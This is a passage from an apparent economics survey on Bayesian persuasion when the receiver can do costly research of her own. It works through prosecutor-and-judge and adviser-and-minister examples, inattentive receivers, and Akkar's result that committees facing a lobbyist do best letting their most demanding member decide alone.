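Matysková and Montes (2021), in the discussion paper of the same title, prove that the sender always has a best experiment after which the receiver does no research. The proof starts from the fact that reductions in entropy add up, so under the Shannon cost two rounds of research cost exactly as much as one round that leads to the same final beliefs. Matysková (2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the receiver therefore never wants a second round. If she expected some finding to make her continue, she would have included the further research in her original plan at no extra cost.

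The receiver would also stop at those final beliefs if someone else had brought her to them, because the cost of further research depends only on her current beliefs. Suppose the sender is considering an experiment that would lead her to investigate. He can replace it with one that takes her straight to the beliefs her investigation would have produced. Such an experiment exists because those beliefs still average to the prior. She then does no research and makes the same decisions with the same probabilities, so he gets the same payoff and she saves the cost of investigating.

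For example, suppose λ is 1 and the prosecutor runs the test that worked on a judge without an investigator. The test clears 40 of 100 defendants and leaves the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt for each of the other 60. She now investigates those 60. Her probability of guilt falls to 0.27 for half of them and rises to 0.73 for the other half, and she convicts the 30 at 0.73. The prosecutor could do this research for her by sorting the 60 into the same two groups.

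He can then improve the test as he would for a judge without an investigator. About eight of the 30 people acquitted at a belief of 0.27 are guilty. If the test also incriminates these eight, it can incriminate about three more innocent people while keeping the judge's belief at 0.73, so convictions rise from 30 to 41.

The judge does no research in this equilibrium, but her ability to do it still constrains the prosecutor. If he raised her belief to only 0.6, she would start investigating and might acquit. He can still find his best experiment by graphing his payoff against her belief. His payoff is now 0 up to a belief of 0.27, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.73, and stays there. The concave closure runs from the origin to the point at 0.73, and its height at the prior is 0.3/0.73, or 0.41.

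### The judge with an investigator of her own

The same calculation at other prices gives these results. The last column shows what the judge would get, after paying for research, if there were no prosecutor.

| Price of research, λ | Judge convicts at once from | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Judge's payoff without a prosecutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (no research) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
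| 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The prosecutor's test always incriminates all 30 guilty defendants. It also incriminates 30 × e^(−1/λ) innocent people, which is 30 when research is impossible, about 11 when λ is 1, and about 4 when λ is 0.5.

The judge gains far more from having both the prosecutor and the investigator than from having either one alone. With λ at 1 and no prosecutor, she would investigate from her prior of 0.3 and be right 73 percent of the time, but the research would reduce her payoff by about 0.03. That would leave her with 0.70, almost exactly what she gets by acquitting everybody. With the prosecutor and no investigator, she also gets 0.70. With both, she gets 0.89, and nothing is deducted for research.

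The judge's option to investigate is nearly worthless when she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, because she already leans clearly towards acquittal. At 0.5, the option would add about 0.12 to her payoff. The prosecutor would like to leave her at 0.5, so the option is most valuable where he would otherwise take advantage of her.

For the prosecutor, a judge with λ at 1 is equivalent to a judge who can't investigate and convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.73. The judge doesn't need to commit to this stricter standard, because at a belief of 0.6 she would rather investigate than convict.

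The prosecutor also loses less from a mistake when the judge can investigate. If she can't, a test that leaves her belief in guilt at 0.49 instead of 0.50 gets no convictions. If she can, and the prosecutor designs his test for λ = 1 when the true price is 0.9, the "guilty" result falls just short of her threshold for convicting without research. She does a little research and still convicts 96 percent of those defendants. He gets 39.3 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 39.9 from the best test for the true price.

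In other models, the sender knows less about what the receiver can find out. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) studies a sender who is unsure about the receivers' costly research. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) considers a receiver who may check the sender's result or ask another expert about it. In the second model, the receiver does no extra research if the sender stays silent, because he has given her nothing to check.

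### More states and more actions

With the Shannon cost, a simple formula identifies where the receiver stops, however many states and actions there are. She takes action a without research if, for every other action a′,

Σ μ(ω) × e^((u(a′,ω) − u(a,ω))/λ) ≤ 1,

where u(a,ω) is her payoff from action a in state ω. Matysková and Montes take this condition from earlier work by Caplin, Dean and Leahy on costly attention.

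The condition fits into Alonso and Câmara's linear program for a yes-or-no decision. The constraint in that program uses δ(ω), the voter's net payoff from approving in state ω. If she can investigate, 1 − e^(−δ(ω)/λ) replaces δ(ω). The states stay in the same order, so the cutoff rule still holds.

It does change how much each kind of mistake counts. Consider again the single voter whose payoffs from approving good, middling and bad proposals are 1, −1 and −2:

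| Price of research, λ | Weight on good, middling, bad | Middling proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Total approved | Voter's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | 1, −1, −2 | all | 10% | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.18, −0.22, −0.49 | all | 4% | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.39, −0.65, −1.72 | 91% | none | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.63, −1.72, −6.39 | 55% | none | 0.41 | 0.19 |

A bad proposal uses up twice as much of the voter's goodwill as a middling one when research is impossible, and 3.7 times as much at λ = 1. Even a small risk of a serious mistake makes research worthwhile for the voter, so the politician has to remove bad proposals first.

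If the receiver has more than two actions, the beliefs at which she stops and takes a given action form a region with straight edges. The sender only needs to consider the corners of these regions. Matysková and Montes turn this into a procedure that a computer can carry out:

1. Find the corners of each region.
2. List every set of corners that contains no more corners than there are states and whose beliefs can average to the prior.
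3. Work out how likely each belief in a set must be for the average to equal the prior.
4. Calculate the sender's expected payoff from each set and choose the best.

The list of corners is finite under the Shannon cost. The argument that the receiver does no research also holds for any cost that, like the Shannon cost, equals a price times the expected fall in some fixed measure of uncertainty, but the list may then be infinite. *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition* (Montes, 2025) gives an example of such a cost for which the sender has no best experiment.

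### Who gains when research becomes cheaper

Matysková and Montes prove that the sender never gains when the research cost λ falls. If the receiver prefers to research at some belief when λ is high, she also prefers to when λ is low. A lower λ therefore shrinks the set of beliefs at which she decides without researching, which leaves the sender fewer experiments to choose from.

This proof assumes the sender can commit to every disclosure in advance. *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2020) studies a sender who releases information over several periods and can't commit in advance to later releases. The listener also receives outside news. More informative news can help the sender because it eases the conflict between what she wants to disclose now and what she will want to disclose later.

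With two states and two actions, cheaper research never makes the receiver worse off if the sender gains from persuasion at every price and a technical condition rules out ties in his preferences. If the two parties agree about what to do in each state, the sender discloses everything whatever λ is. If he always wants the same action, as the prosecutor does, he moves her belief exactly to the threshold at which she takes it. A lower price moves that threshold further from 0.5, so he has to give her better evidence.

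When the receiver has more actions to choose from, cheaper research can leave her with less information. Matysková and Montes give an example in which the state is either −1 or 1, each with probability 0.5, and the receiver picks a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants her action to be twice the state, while the sender wants it to equal the state. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. An adviser might be in the sender's position if he agreed with a minister about which way policy should move but expected her to overreact.

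If the sender revealed the state, the receiver would choose −2 or 2, and he would lose 1. If he revealed nothing, she would choose 0, and he would also lose 1. He does better by leaving her fairly sure but not certain, so that she chooses −1 or 1. When she can't do research, he brings her belief that the state is 1 to either 0.125 or 0.875. If her belief were below 0.125 or above 0.875, she would switch to −2 or 2.

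If she can investigate, a belief of 0.875 is no longer safe for him. She is close to choosing 2, so she would look for the evidence that might justify it. He has to leave her less sure, where more research doesn't seem worth the cost:

| Price of research, λ | Belief that the state is 1 | Receiver's payoff | Sender's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | 0.125 or 0.875 | −2.00 | −0.50 |
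| 15 | 0.16 or 0.84 | −2.25 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 0.17 or 0.83 | −2.38 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 0.21 or 0.79 | −2.67 | −0.83 |
| Below about 6 | 0 or 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

As the price of research falls from infinity to 6, both the sender and the receiver become worse off. She does no research at these prices, so the option doesn't benefit her, and it leads the sender to tell her less. She would be better off if she could credibly give it up. The situation reverses below about 6, where research is so cheap that whenever she is in doubt, she investigates until she is confident enough to take an extreme action. The sender can no longer get a moderate action from her, so he reveals the state to ensure that she at least moves in the right direction.

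The judge has no moderate verdict, so the prosecutor can only respond to her investigator by making her more certain. The adviser, however, wants the minister to choose an action in the middle of the range, which happens only if the minister's belief falls between a lower and an upper limit. Cheaper research brings these limits closer together, so the adviser can no longer use an experiment that raises the minister's belief to the old upper limit.

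If instead the receiver is the conservative and the sender the extremist, the sender reveals the state no matter what research costs her. She will never take an extreme action, so the best he can do is keep her from moving in the wrong direction. Matysková and Montes add that cheaper research can hurt the receiver with as few as three actions and two states, even if the sender cares only about which action she takes.

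### When the sender wants her to investigate

The sender can take over the receiver's research only if he can reproduce its effects without changing what she does next. He may be unable to do so when she cannot choose how thoroughly to investigate. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) studies certifiers who combine what an applicant discloses with their own tests. Matysková and Montes describe its version with two states and two actions, in which the certifier can pay a fixed fee for a single test of fixed accuracy.

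Suppose the judge can buy a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, the accuracy that Matysková and Montes use in an example of their own. If the fee is c and she follows the test, her payoff is 0.8 − c. She therefore buys it whenever she would otherwise be right less often than that, which means at beliefs between 0.2 + c and 0.8 − c. With the prior at 0.3, the prosecutor's best experiment has these effects per 100 defendants:

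| Fee for the test | Beliefs the prosecutor aims for | Convictions | Judge's payoff after fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 42.7 | 78.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 41.5 | 75.0 |
| 0.07 | 0 and 0.73 | 41.1 | 88.9 |
| 0.10 | 0 and 0.70 | 42.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.20 | 0 and 0.60 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.30 or more | 0 and 0.50 | 60.0 | 70.0 |

When the fee is 0.07 or higher, the prosecutor behaves as he did before, and the judge never buys the test. When it is below about 0.064, he does better by getting her to use it. At a fee of 0.02, he clears nobody. His evidence leaves her belief in guilt at 0.78 for 14 defendants, whom she convicts, and at 0.22 for the other 86, just high enough to make the test worthwhile. The test incriminates 28 of those 86, nearly half of whom are innocent, so its errors get him convictions that his own evidence would not have supported.

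The judge would get the same payoff of 78 by ignoring the prosecutor and testing everyone. With a fee of 0.07, she would get almost 89. The prosecutor also does best when the fee is very low or very high, whereas with the Shannon cost, lowering the cost of research never helps him. A judge facing that cost could adapt her investigation to each interim belief, so the prosecutor would have no fixed error rate to exploit.

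Bizzotto and colleagues trace the problem to the certifier's inability to commit to how much information she will acquire. The working-paper version of *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* adds that cheaper or more accurate tests can lead to less disclosure and worse certification, and that approvers can do better by committing to simple testing rules. Suppose the judge commits never to test a defendant whose probability of guilt is below 0.5 after the prosecutor's evidence. With a fee of 0.02, the prosecutor then gains nothing from leaving defendants at 0.22. He instead designs his evidence to leave each defendant at either 0 or 0.78, which gets him 38.5 convictions and raises the judge's payoff from 78 to 91.5. The judge has to commit in advance because she would want to test a defendant left at 0.3.

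The no-research result can also fail when research becomes cheaper as the receiver becomes surer, perhaps because she then knows where to look or whom to ask. In another example from Matysková and Montes, the receiver can back either of two equally likely states, which pays 1 if she is right and −2 if she is wrong, or take a safe option that pays 0. The sender most wants her to back state 1. As her belief in state 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.88, her price of research falls from 3 to 1.5.

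The outsider's best experiment leaves the receiver either certain that state 1 is false or about 75 percent sure that it is true. In the second case, research costs her about 2.1, and she investigates until, usually, she is 81 percent sure and backs state 1. He can't take her straight to 81 percent, because research would then cost only 1.8 and she would keep investigating until she reached 84 percent or changed her mind. His expected payoff is 1.21 if he lets her do the research and at most 1.14 if he prevents it.

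### When reading the sender's own report takes effort

So far the receiver has learned the sender's result without effort. In practice a politician may not read a long study, and a viewer may ignore an advertisement. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models a receiver who knows how the sender designed his experiment but must make an effort to see the result. The more effort she makes, the more likely she is to see it. If she doesn't see it, she acts on her prior.

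The prosecutor's original test would fail with such a judge. It leaves her no better off than acquitting everyone, so if reading the report takes any effort, she won't read it. He has to design a test that improves her decisions enough to justify that effort.

Suppose that reading the report with probability e costs her ke²/2. If the report would raise her payoff by G, she reads it for certain when G is at least k, and otherwise with probability G/k. The prosecutor's best test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants, and the number of innocent ones depends on k:

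| Effort cost, k | Innocent people the test incriminates | Chance that she reads the report | Convictions | Judge's payoff after effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 77.5 |

Up to a cost of 0.3, the prosecutor improves the report just enough for the judge to read it every time. If he incriminated 25 innocent people instead of 20 at a cost of 0.1, she would read the report only half the time, and he would get 27.5 convictions instead of 50. Once the report is perfect, he cannot improve it further, so any further rise in the cost only makes her read it less often.

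The judge benefits when her own research takes little effort, because she is then harder to convince. But she can lose when the prosecutor's report is easy to read, because she will read it even if it is nearly useless to her, and he has no reason to give her a better one.

Wei (2021), in *Persuasion under costly learning*, finds the same pattern in a model with two states and two actions, where the receiver can also choose which parts of the sender's message to study closely. According to Dall'Ara's summary, the best experiment in Wei's model has two results, and the receiver gives it her full attention. Matysková and Montes report that the receiver's payoff doesn't always rise as attention becomes easier, because a sender who can count on her attention tells her very little of use.

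In Dall'Ara's main model, the receiver also has private information about the value of her alternative to the action the sender wants, and about how much effort attention takes her. The state can take any value in a range, and the sender wants her to take the action whatever the state is. If one value of her alternative is most likely and other values are less likely the further they are from it, his best policy is to reveal low states exactly and report high ones only as "high". He reveals less when attention takes no effort than when it takes a little.

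### Free information before or after her research

The receiver may also have to do her research before the free information arrives. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, show that the promise of free information makes undecided people do less research and people who already lean one way do more.

Suppose evidence comes in pieces of fixed strength. If someone leans clearly towards one option, a single piece won't change her mind whatever it shows, so she must buy several pieces or none. If more evidence is coming anyway, a single piece might be decisive in combination with it. Any piece of evidence would settle the matter for an undecided person, so the promised evidence is a substitute for buying her own.

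Aycinena and colleagues tested this with 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in the United States. Each had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 60 balls of its own colour and 40 of the other. The students got four free draws and could buy up to five more. Some saw all the free draws before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

Suppose the free draws a student has seen include two more red balls than blue ones. She should then believe that the jar is red with probability 9/13, or about 0.69. If no more free draws are coming, she would have to buy at least three balls to have any chance of changing her guess. If two are still to come, buying just one ball could change it. She would switch to blue if the bought ball and both free ones were blue, whereas the two free blue balls alone would only produce a tie.

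In this position, students chose to buy at least one draw 35 percent of the time when no free draws were still to come, and 54 percent of the time when two were. Among students who faced both situations, the figures were 31 and 41 percent. The promise of free draws also raised the average number of draws bought, by 37 percent in the first comparison and 16 percent in the second, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. When the draws so far had left students undecided, the promise reduced buying, as the theory predicts. Overall, students bought more draws than the theory predicts, and their attitudes to risk don't explain the difference.

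The additional research did not improve decisions. Students who leaned one way guessed correctly no more often when they were still waiting for free draws than when they had already seen them all.

The free draws in this experiment were neutral, but a promised test from an interested party can have a similar effect. At a research price of 2, the judge does no research at her prior of 0.3 if she expects no other evidence. But if she knows that the prosecutor's original test will follow, she investigates first. A "guilty" result alone would leave her exactly undecided, so even slight evidence of her own would determine whether she should convict on it. She stops investigating when her belief reaches about 0.23, where she will acquit whatever the test shows, or about 0.38, where she will follow the test. The test then produces about 31 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 60 if she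 did no research.

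## Choosing a voting rule when members can investigate too

Committee members can often do their own research before they vote, as when legislators have staff or regulators have laboratories. Such a committee wants a voting rule that gets lobbyists to provide good evidence but also gives members a reason to investigate when that evidence is weak.

Earlier work gives conflicting advice on these two aims. Alonso and Câmara's politician provides better evidence when he needs more votes, but their committee members can't investigate. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) studies members who investigate without an outsider, and finds that unanimity can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) combines both sources of information in one model and concludes that the committee should let its most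 demanding member decide alone.

### The model and the theorem

A lobbyist wants a proposal to pass whether it is good or bad. The members all want to pass it if it is good and block it if it is bad, but they differ in how sure they need to be. A bad proposal costs every member 1 and a good one gives member i a benefit of uᵢ, so her indifference threshold is 1/(1 + uᵢ). The game has three stages:

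1. The lobbyist publicly runs any experiment he likes, at no cost.
2. Each member sees the result and can then do research at her own expense. She doesn't see what the others investigate or what they find.
3. The members vote simultaneously, and the voting rule turns their votes into a decision.

Akkar allows almost any voting rule. The rule may weight some votes more heavily, offer more than two options on the ballot, or let the votes set the odds in a lottery. The main requirement is that some combination of votes is certain to pass the proposal and another is certain to block it.

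Research costs have the same general form as in the previous section, though members may differ in their prices and in how they measure uncertainty. Each member can therefore be described by the upper persuasion threshold she would have if she decided alone. Akkar calls the member with the highest threshold the most demanding.

According to the theorem, letting this member decide alone does at least as well as any other simultaneous voting rule on each of three measures: how often a good proposal is blocked, how often a bad one passes, and how much each member expects to spend on research. The members therefore don't have to agree on how to weigh these measures against each other.

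### A committee with unequal research costs

Consider again the committee with indifference thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 and a prior of 0.3. Suppose the member with the lowest threshold has an expert staff and can do research at a Shannon price of 0.5. The other two pay 2 and 5. I​n what follows they are the analyst, the generalist and the sceptic. For a member with indifference threshold t and price λ, the no-research condition from Matysková and Montes gives an upper persuasion threshold of

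(1 − e^(−1/λ)) / (1 − e^(−1/(λt))).

If each member in turn were the only one to decide, the lobbyist's best experiment would have these results per 100 proposals:

| Sole decider | Indifference threshold | Price of research | Upper persuasion threshold | Proposals passed | Bad ones among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 34 | 4 |
| Generalist | 0.60 | 2 | 0.70 | 43 | 13 |
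| Sceptic | 0.75 | 5 | 0.77 | 39 | 9 |

The analyst is the most demanding member, even though she has the mildest bias against the proposal. She would investigate at any belief between 0.12 and 0.88. The sceptic would investigate only between 0.72 and 0.77, because research is so expensive for her that she approves almost as soon as she leans in favour.

A committee that picked its decider by bias alone would choose the sceptic, who would let through more than twice as many bad proposals as the analyst would. Even the sceptic would rather leave the decision to the analyst. She gains 1/3 from each good proposal approved and loses 1 from each bad one, so over the 100 proposals her payoff is 5.9 if the analyst decides and 1.3 if she does.

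The committee would do better still if it could move the analyst's staff to the sceptic's office. At a price of 0.5, the sceptic's upper threshold would be 0.93, and only about two bad proposals would pass. As with the judge's investigator, the staff would never have to do any research.

### Why no other rule does better

The first step of the proof deals with a single decider. Her colleagues' votes don't count, so they have no reason to investigate. The lobbyist then faces the one-receiver problem that Matysková and Montes solved, so he leaves the decider's belief either at 0 or at her upper persuasion threshold. She doesn't investigate, and she never blocks a good proposal. When the analyst is the decider, all 30 good proposals pass, and so do four bad ones.

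We next show that a belief high enough for the most demanding member stops research under every other rule too. Suppose the lobbyist's result brings the committee to 0.88, and each member expects the others to do no research and to cast the votes that pass the proposal. Research could then help a member only by revealing bad news that makes her change her vote. Under the rule in force, that change would lower the chance of passing from 1 to some number d. If she were the sole decider, it would lower the chance to 0.

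Any research is therefore worth only 1 − d times as much to her as to a sole decider, but it costs the same. At a belief of 0.88, no member would investigate even if she decided alone, so she doesn't investigate when she has less influence. She also prefers the proposal to pass, so she votes for it, as the others expected.

Sharing power has the same effect on a member as raising the cost of her research. If a "no" from the analyst reduced the chance of passing only to one half, her research would have to achieve twice as much to justify its cost, as if that cost had doubled from 0.5 to 1. She would then stop investigating at a belief of 0.73 instead of 0.88.

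Under any other voting rule, the lobbyist can therefore run the experiment he would use on the most demanding member, and a favourable result will still get the proposal passed. So every rule passes at least 34 proposals in 100, and a rule passes more if he has a better experiment for it.

The analyst passes all 30 good proposals, so a rule that passes at least as many proposals in total can't pass fewer bad ones. If it blocked two of the good ones, it would have to pass at least six bad ones to reach the same total. Nobody pays for research when the analyst decides, so no rule can cost the members less.

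Akkar also proves that no rule induces the lobbyist to run a more informative experiment in Blackwell's sense, except where he would do no better with a less informative one. Extra information would have to split up the belief at which approval is already certain, which can only lose him votes. This alone doesn't prove the theorem, because a rule that drew less information from the lobbyist might compensate by leading the members to do more research. The lobbyist prevents this because decisions better than the analyst's could only come from passing fewer bad proposals, which is never in his interest, and he can always provide enough evidence to keep the members from investigating.

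### What happens under ordinary voting rules

The same committee shows how a vote can weaken the incentive to investigate. Under simple majority, the lobbyist needs to bring the common belief only to 0.75. All three members then favour the proposal and vote for it if nobody investigates. No single vote can change the result, so even the analyst has no reason to pay for research that she would certainly do if she were deciding alone. The lobbyist gets at least 40 proposals passed.

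When one vote is enough, a belief of 0.6 will do. The analyst and the generalist both vote yes, and each knows that the proposal would pass on the other's vote. These are the members' total payoffs over 100 proposals, after any research costs:

| Rule | Proposals passed | Bad ones | Analyst's payoff | Generalist's payoff | Sceptic's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst decides | 34.1 | 4.1 | 25.9 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
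| Sceptic decides | 38.7 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| Generalist decides | 43.1 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| Two votes needed | at least 40 | at least 10 | at most 20 | at most 10 | at most 0 |
| One vote needed | at least 50 | at least 20 | at most 10 | at most 0 | at most −10 |

Unanimity comes closest to the analyst's dictatorship. The generalist and the sceptic can vote yes after a favourable result, which leaves the decision to the analyst. She then has the same reasons to investigate as if she decided alone, so this equilibrium produces the figures in the first row. But unanimity doesn't guarantee this equilibrium, because there may be others that the lobbyist prefers.

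Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a different setting, where one party to a joint project tests it and may lie about the result, and the other parties can't investigate. They find that unanimity reduces to a single-person problem here too, since only the party least likely to accept has to be persuaded.

### The equilibrium the lobbyist likes best

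A voting rule can have several equilibria, and Akkar assumes that the committee always plays the one that is best for the lobbyist. This assumption makes majority rule look very bad, because all three members could vote yes on all 100 proposals when no single vote would change the outcome. The table above excludes such equilibria by assuming that members who do no research vote for the outcome they prefer. Akkar points out that the theorem still holds with this restriction, since every member wants the proposal to pass at a belief of 0.88.

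The assumption about research is more serious. At 0.88 nobody investigates because nobody expects the others to. If a member expected her colleagues to investigate, she could no longer be sure how they would vote. She might then want to investigate too before deciding whether to let them block the proposal or try to outvote them, and this could in turn give them a reason to investigate. Akkar compares this with the "encouragement effect" that Bolton and Harris (1999) found among people who learn from one another's experiments, but leaves open when it would occur in a committee.

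So the theorem doesn't rule out that a well-coordinated committee could beat the analyst, but in this example it would gain little. She approves only four bad proposals in 100, and even a rule that blocked all of them at no cost would raise each member's total payoff by just 4.1. The committee could gain more if the prior were high. At a prior of 0.9, the analyst would approve everything without evidence, including the ten bad proposals in every 100.

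A committee that adopts majority rule may get a good equilibrium or a very bad one, and the lobbyist will try to bring about the bad one. If the committee puts the analyst in charge, it knows what it will get, because a sole decider has nobody to coordinate with. This advantage seems to deserve more weight than the theorem's formal claim of dominance.

Akkar's lobbyist speaks to everyone at once, but the theorem also holds if he can send each member a different private message, because he can still use the public experiment whenever that suits him. Private messages can make majority rule much worse for the members, as in the three-member scheme with 96 approvals. They don't help the lobbyist against a sole decider, whose vote always determines the outcome.

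### Two kinds of flaw

With two states, members can differ only in how sure they need to be that a proposal is good, so one of them is the most demanding in every situation. This is not guaranteed if a proposal can be bad in more than one way.

Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 30 are good, 35 are unsafe and 35 are too expensive. A treasurer and a safety officer both gain 1 from a good proposal. The treasurer loses 4 from one that is too expensive and 1 from an unsafe one, and the safety officer's losses are the reverse. Both would block every flawed proposal if they could recognise it. Assume that neither can do any research.

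If the treasurer decides alone, the lobbyist gets all the good proposals passed along with 30 unsafe ones. The treasurer breaks even, and the safety officer loses 90 on net. If the safety officer decides alone, 30 overpriced proposals pass instead and the treasurer bears the loss. Under unanimity the lobbyist has to satisfy both members, so he can get at most six unsafe proposals and six overpriced ones passed, and both members break even. That makes 12 flawed proposals, compared with 30 when either member decides alone, so with three states a single decider can be much worse than a vote.

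The theorem also assumes that the members would agree on what to do if they knew the state. A member who lost from both good and bad proposals could never be persuaded, and if she alone decided, she would reject every proposal. Akkar rules out such members by assuming that nobody's payoff from a good proposal is negative.

### Limits on evidence and on timing

Akkar also tests the assumption that the lobbyist can run any experiment he wants. The theorem still holds if his choice is limited, provided he can run the one experiment that leaves the most demanding member's belief at either 0 or her upper threshold; otherwise it may fail.

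In Akkar's counterexample, the prior is 0.5, the two members have thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6, and research is never worthwhile for either of them. The lobbyist has only two tests, one that leaves the committee at a belief of 0.2 or 0.8 and one that leaves it at 0 or 0.6. If the stricter member decides, he has to use the first test, which passes 40 of the 50 good proposals and ten of the 50 bad ones. If the more lenient member decides, he uses the second, which passes all 50 good proposals and 33 bad ones. The stricter member's dictatorship is therefore no longer better in every respect, because it blocks ten good proposals that the lenient member's would pass.

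Both members would still choose the stricter member to decide, though. Her total payoff is 0 when she decides and −21 when the lenient member does. The lenient member gets 17 when the stricter member decides and 0 when she decides herself. They would disagree if the second test were somewhat different. If it left the committee's belief at 0 or 0.78, only 14 bad proposals would pass when the lenient member decided. The lenient member would then get 19 and prefer to keep the decision, while the stricter member would still be slightly better off deciding herself.

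Akkar's result also depends on the lobbyist presenting his evidence before the decider does her research. If she had to finish her research first, he could no longer do it for her, and the first step of the proof would fail. Like the judge who expects the prosecutor's test, she might spend money on research even at beliefs where she would otherwise do none. Akkar quotes Stephen Breyer's account of American utility regulators to show that real committees get information from both sources, but in that account the agency's staff do research first, and most of the companies' evidence arrives later, as comments on the proposed rule. An agency that wants the benefits of Akkar's arrangement should therefore keep some capacity to investigate after the comments are in.

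### Committees that have to inform themselves

Putting the analyst in charge would achieve much less without a lobbyist. Starting from a prior of 0.3, she would do her own research and pass about 24 proposals, 21 of them good. The research would lower her payoff as much as passing 12 bad proposals would, leaving her with a total of about 6, compared with 26 when a lobbyist is trying to influence her.

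The older literature is about committees whose members must supply all the information themselves, so the voting rule has to make research worth the effort. Persico finds that members do too little research because it is a public good: one member does the work and everyone benefits.

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) explains why majority rule gives members too little reason to investigate. A member's research benefits them only if their vote changes the outcome, which quickly becomes unlikely as the group grows. Members also ignore the benefit of their research to others. The same problems affect more elaborate schemes such as quadratic voting, in which people buy extra votes at a rising price.

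To illustrate Persico's condition on accuracy, suppose a committee has five members, there are two equally likely states, and each member votes as her signal suggests. If signals are right with probability 0.6, a member's vote is pivotal 35 percent of the time under simple majority and 8 percent of the time under unanimity. If they are right with probability 0.95, it is pivotal 1 percent of the time under simple majority and 41 percent under unanimity. Accurate signals usually agree, so a simple majority seldom depends on one vote, while under unanimity one dissent is often enough to change the outcome. A rule close to unanimity can therefore motivate members to investigate when their signals are accurate, but gives them little reason to do so when their signals are poor. Persico shows that the condition doesn't depend on the voters' preferences or on the cost of information.

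*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) shows that when jurors already have private information, a large jury's verdict under unanimity depends entirely on the evidence of its most doubtful members. How well unanimity works therefore depends on how reliably such doubts indicate innocence. This qualifies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's (1998) well-known argument that strategic jurors make unanimity a poor rule.

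Persico considers only rules that count votes against a threshold, and the best of these also makes the best statistical use of the members' signals. *Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) shows that, with a wider choice of rules, it can be better to waste some of the information. Suppose three jurors are available, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each juror can buy a signal that is right with probability 0.9. She buys it only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least eight percentage points. If the other two buy signals, then under majority rule hers matters only when they disagree. It raises the chance of a correct verdict by only 7.2 points, so the three jurors won't all buy one.

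Suppose the court announces that when the jurors split two to one, it will side with the minority about 4 percent of the time. An uninformed juror would often contradict two colleagues who are both right, and each such split now carries a small risk of a wrong verdict. That risk is just enough to make all three jurors buy signals. The verdict is then right 96 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if only one juror is informed and 97 percent if the signals were free.

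In Gerardi and Yariv's model, the designer chooses the size of the committee and the distortion that adds most to members' incentives to investigate for each unit of accuracy lost. More accurate signals can make the best committee size either larger or smaller.

Asking members one at a time can do better than a simultaneous vote. Gershkov and Szentes (2009) study members with identical preferences in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*. In the best scheme they find, the organiser picks a member at random to investigate and report, then picks another if necessary. Members don't learn their place in the queue or what earlier members reported. A member who is asked knows only that the question is still open, which makes her own research more likely to matter.

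If the organiser must always make the best use of the reports received, she stops collecting them once they are conclusive enough, and the required standard falls with each report. This restriction does not make her worse off when the signals are imprecise enough. When research is very cheap, she does better by sometimes ignoring what the reports imply.

In these three models, the best arrangement depends on the members' cost of research or its accuracy. Under Akkar's assumptions, these details determine only who should decide. Because the lobbyist provides the information, the rule doesn't have to make anyone do research, only ensure that one person would if the lobbyist provided less.

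### Dividing research from decisions

One decisive member also appears in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2018), which has no lobbyist and lets a designer choose the members as well as the voting rule. The designer does best with a committee that must decide unanimously, in which one moderately biased member has the decisive vote. The others, all strongly biased in the opposite direction, supply information. Zhao also finds that, under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information.

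Members can also gather information together over time and vote on when to stop. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) finds that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while a few impatient members can more easily end deliberation early under majority rule. Yet a balanced committee would unanimously prefer to have a moderate chairman control the deliberation, deciding how much the committee learns but not what it does with the information. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2021) studied groups in a laboratory and likewise found majority decisions especially hasty and inaccurate.

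Other researchers change who pays for the evidence or who sees it. In Eliaz and Eilat's *Collective Information Acquisition*, the members jointly choose one public study and share its cost before they vote. Only each member knows what she stands to gain, so even the best scheme for choosing the study involves some distortion. In Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada's *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies*, voters can share their findings freely before a majority vote. Some voters then leave the research to others, but the discussion can also encourage a few to become experts, and decisions may become more accurate.

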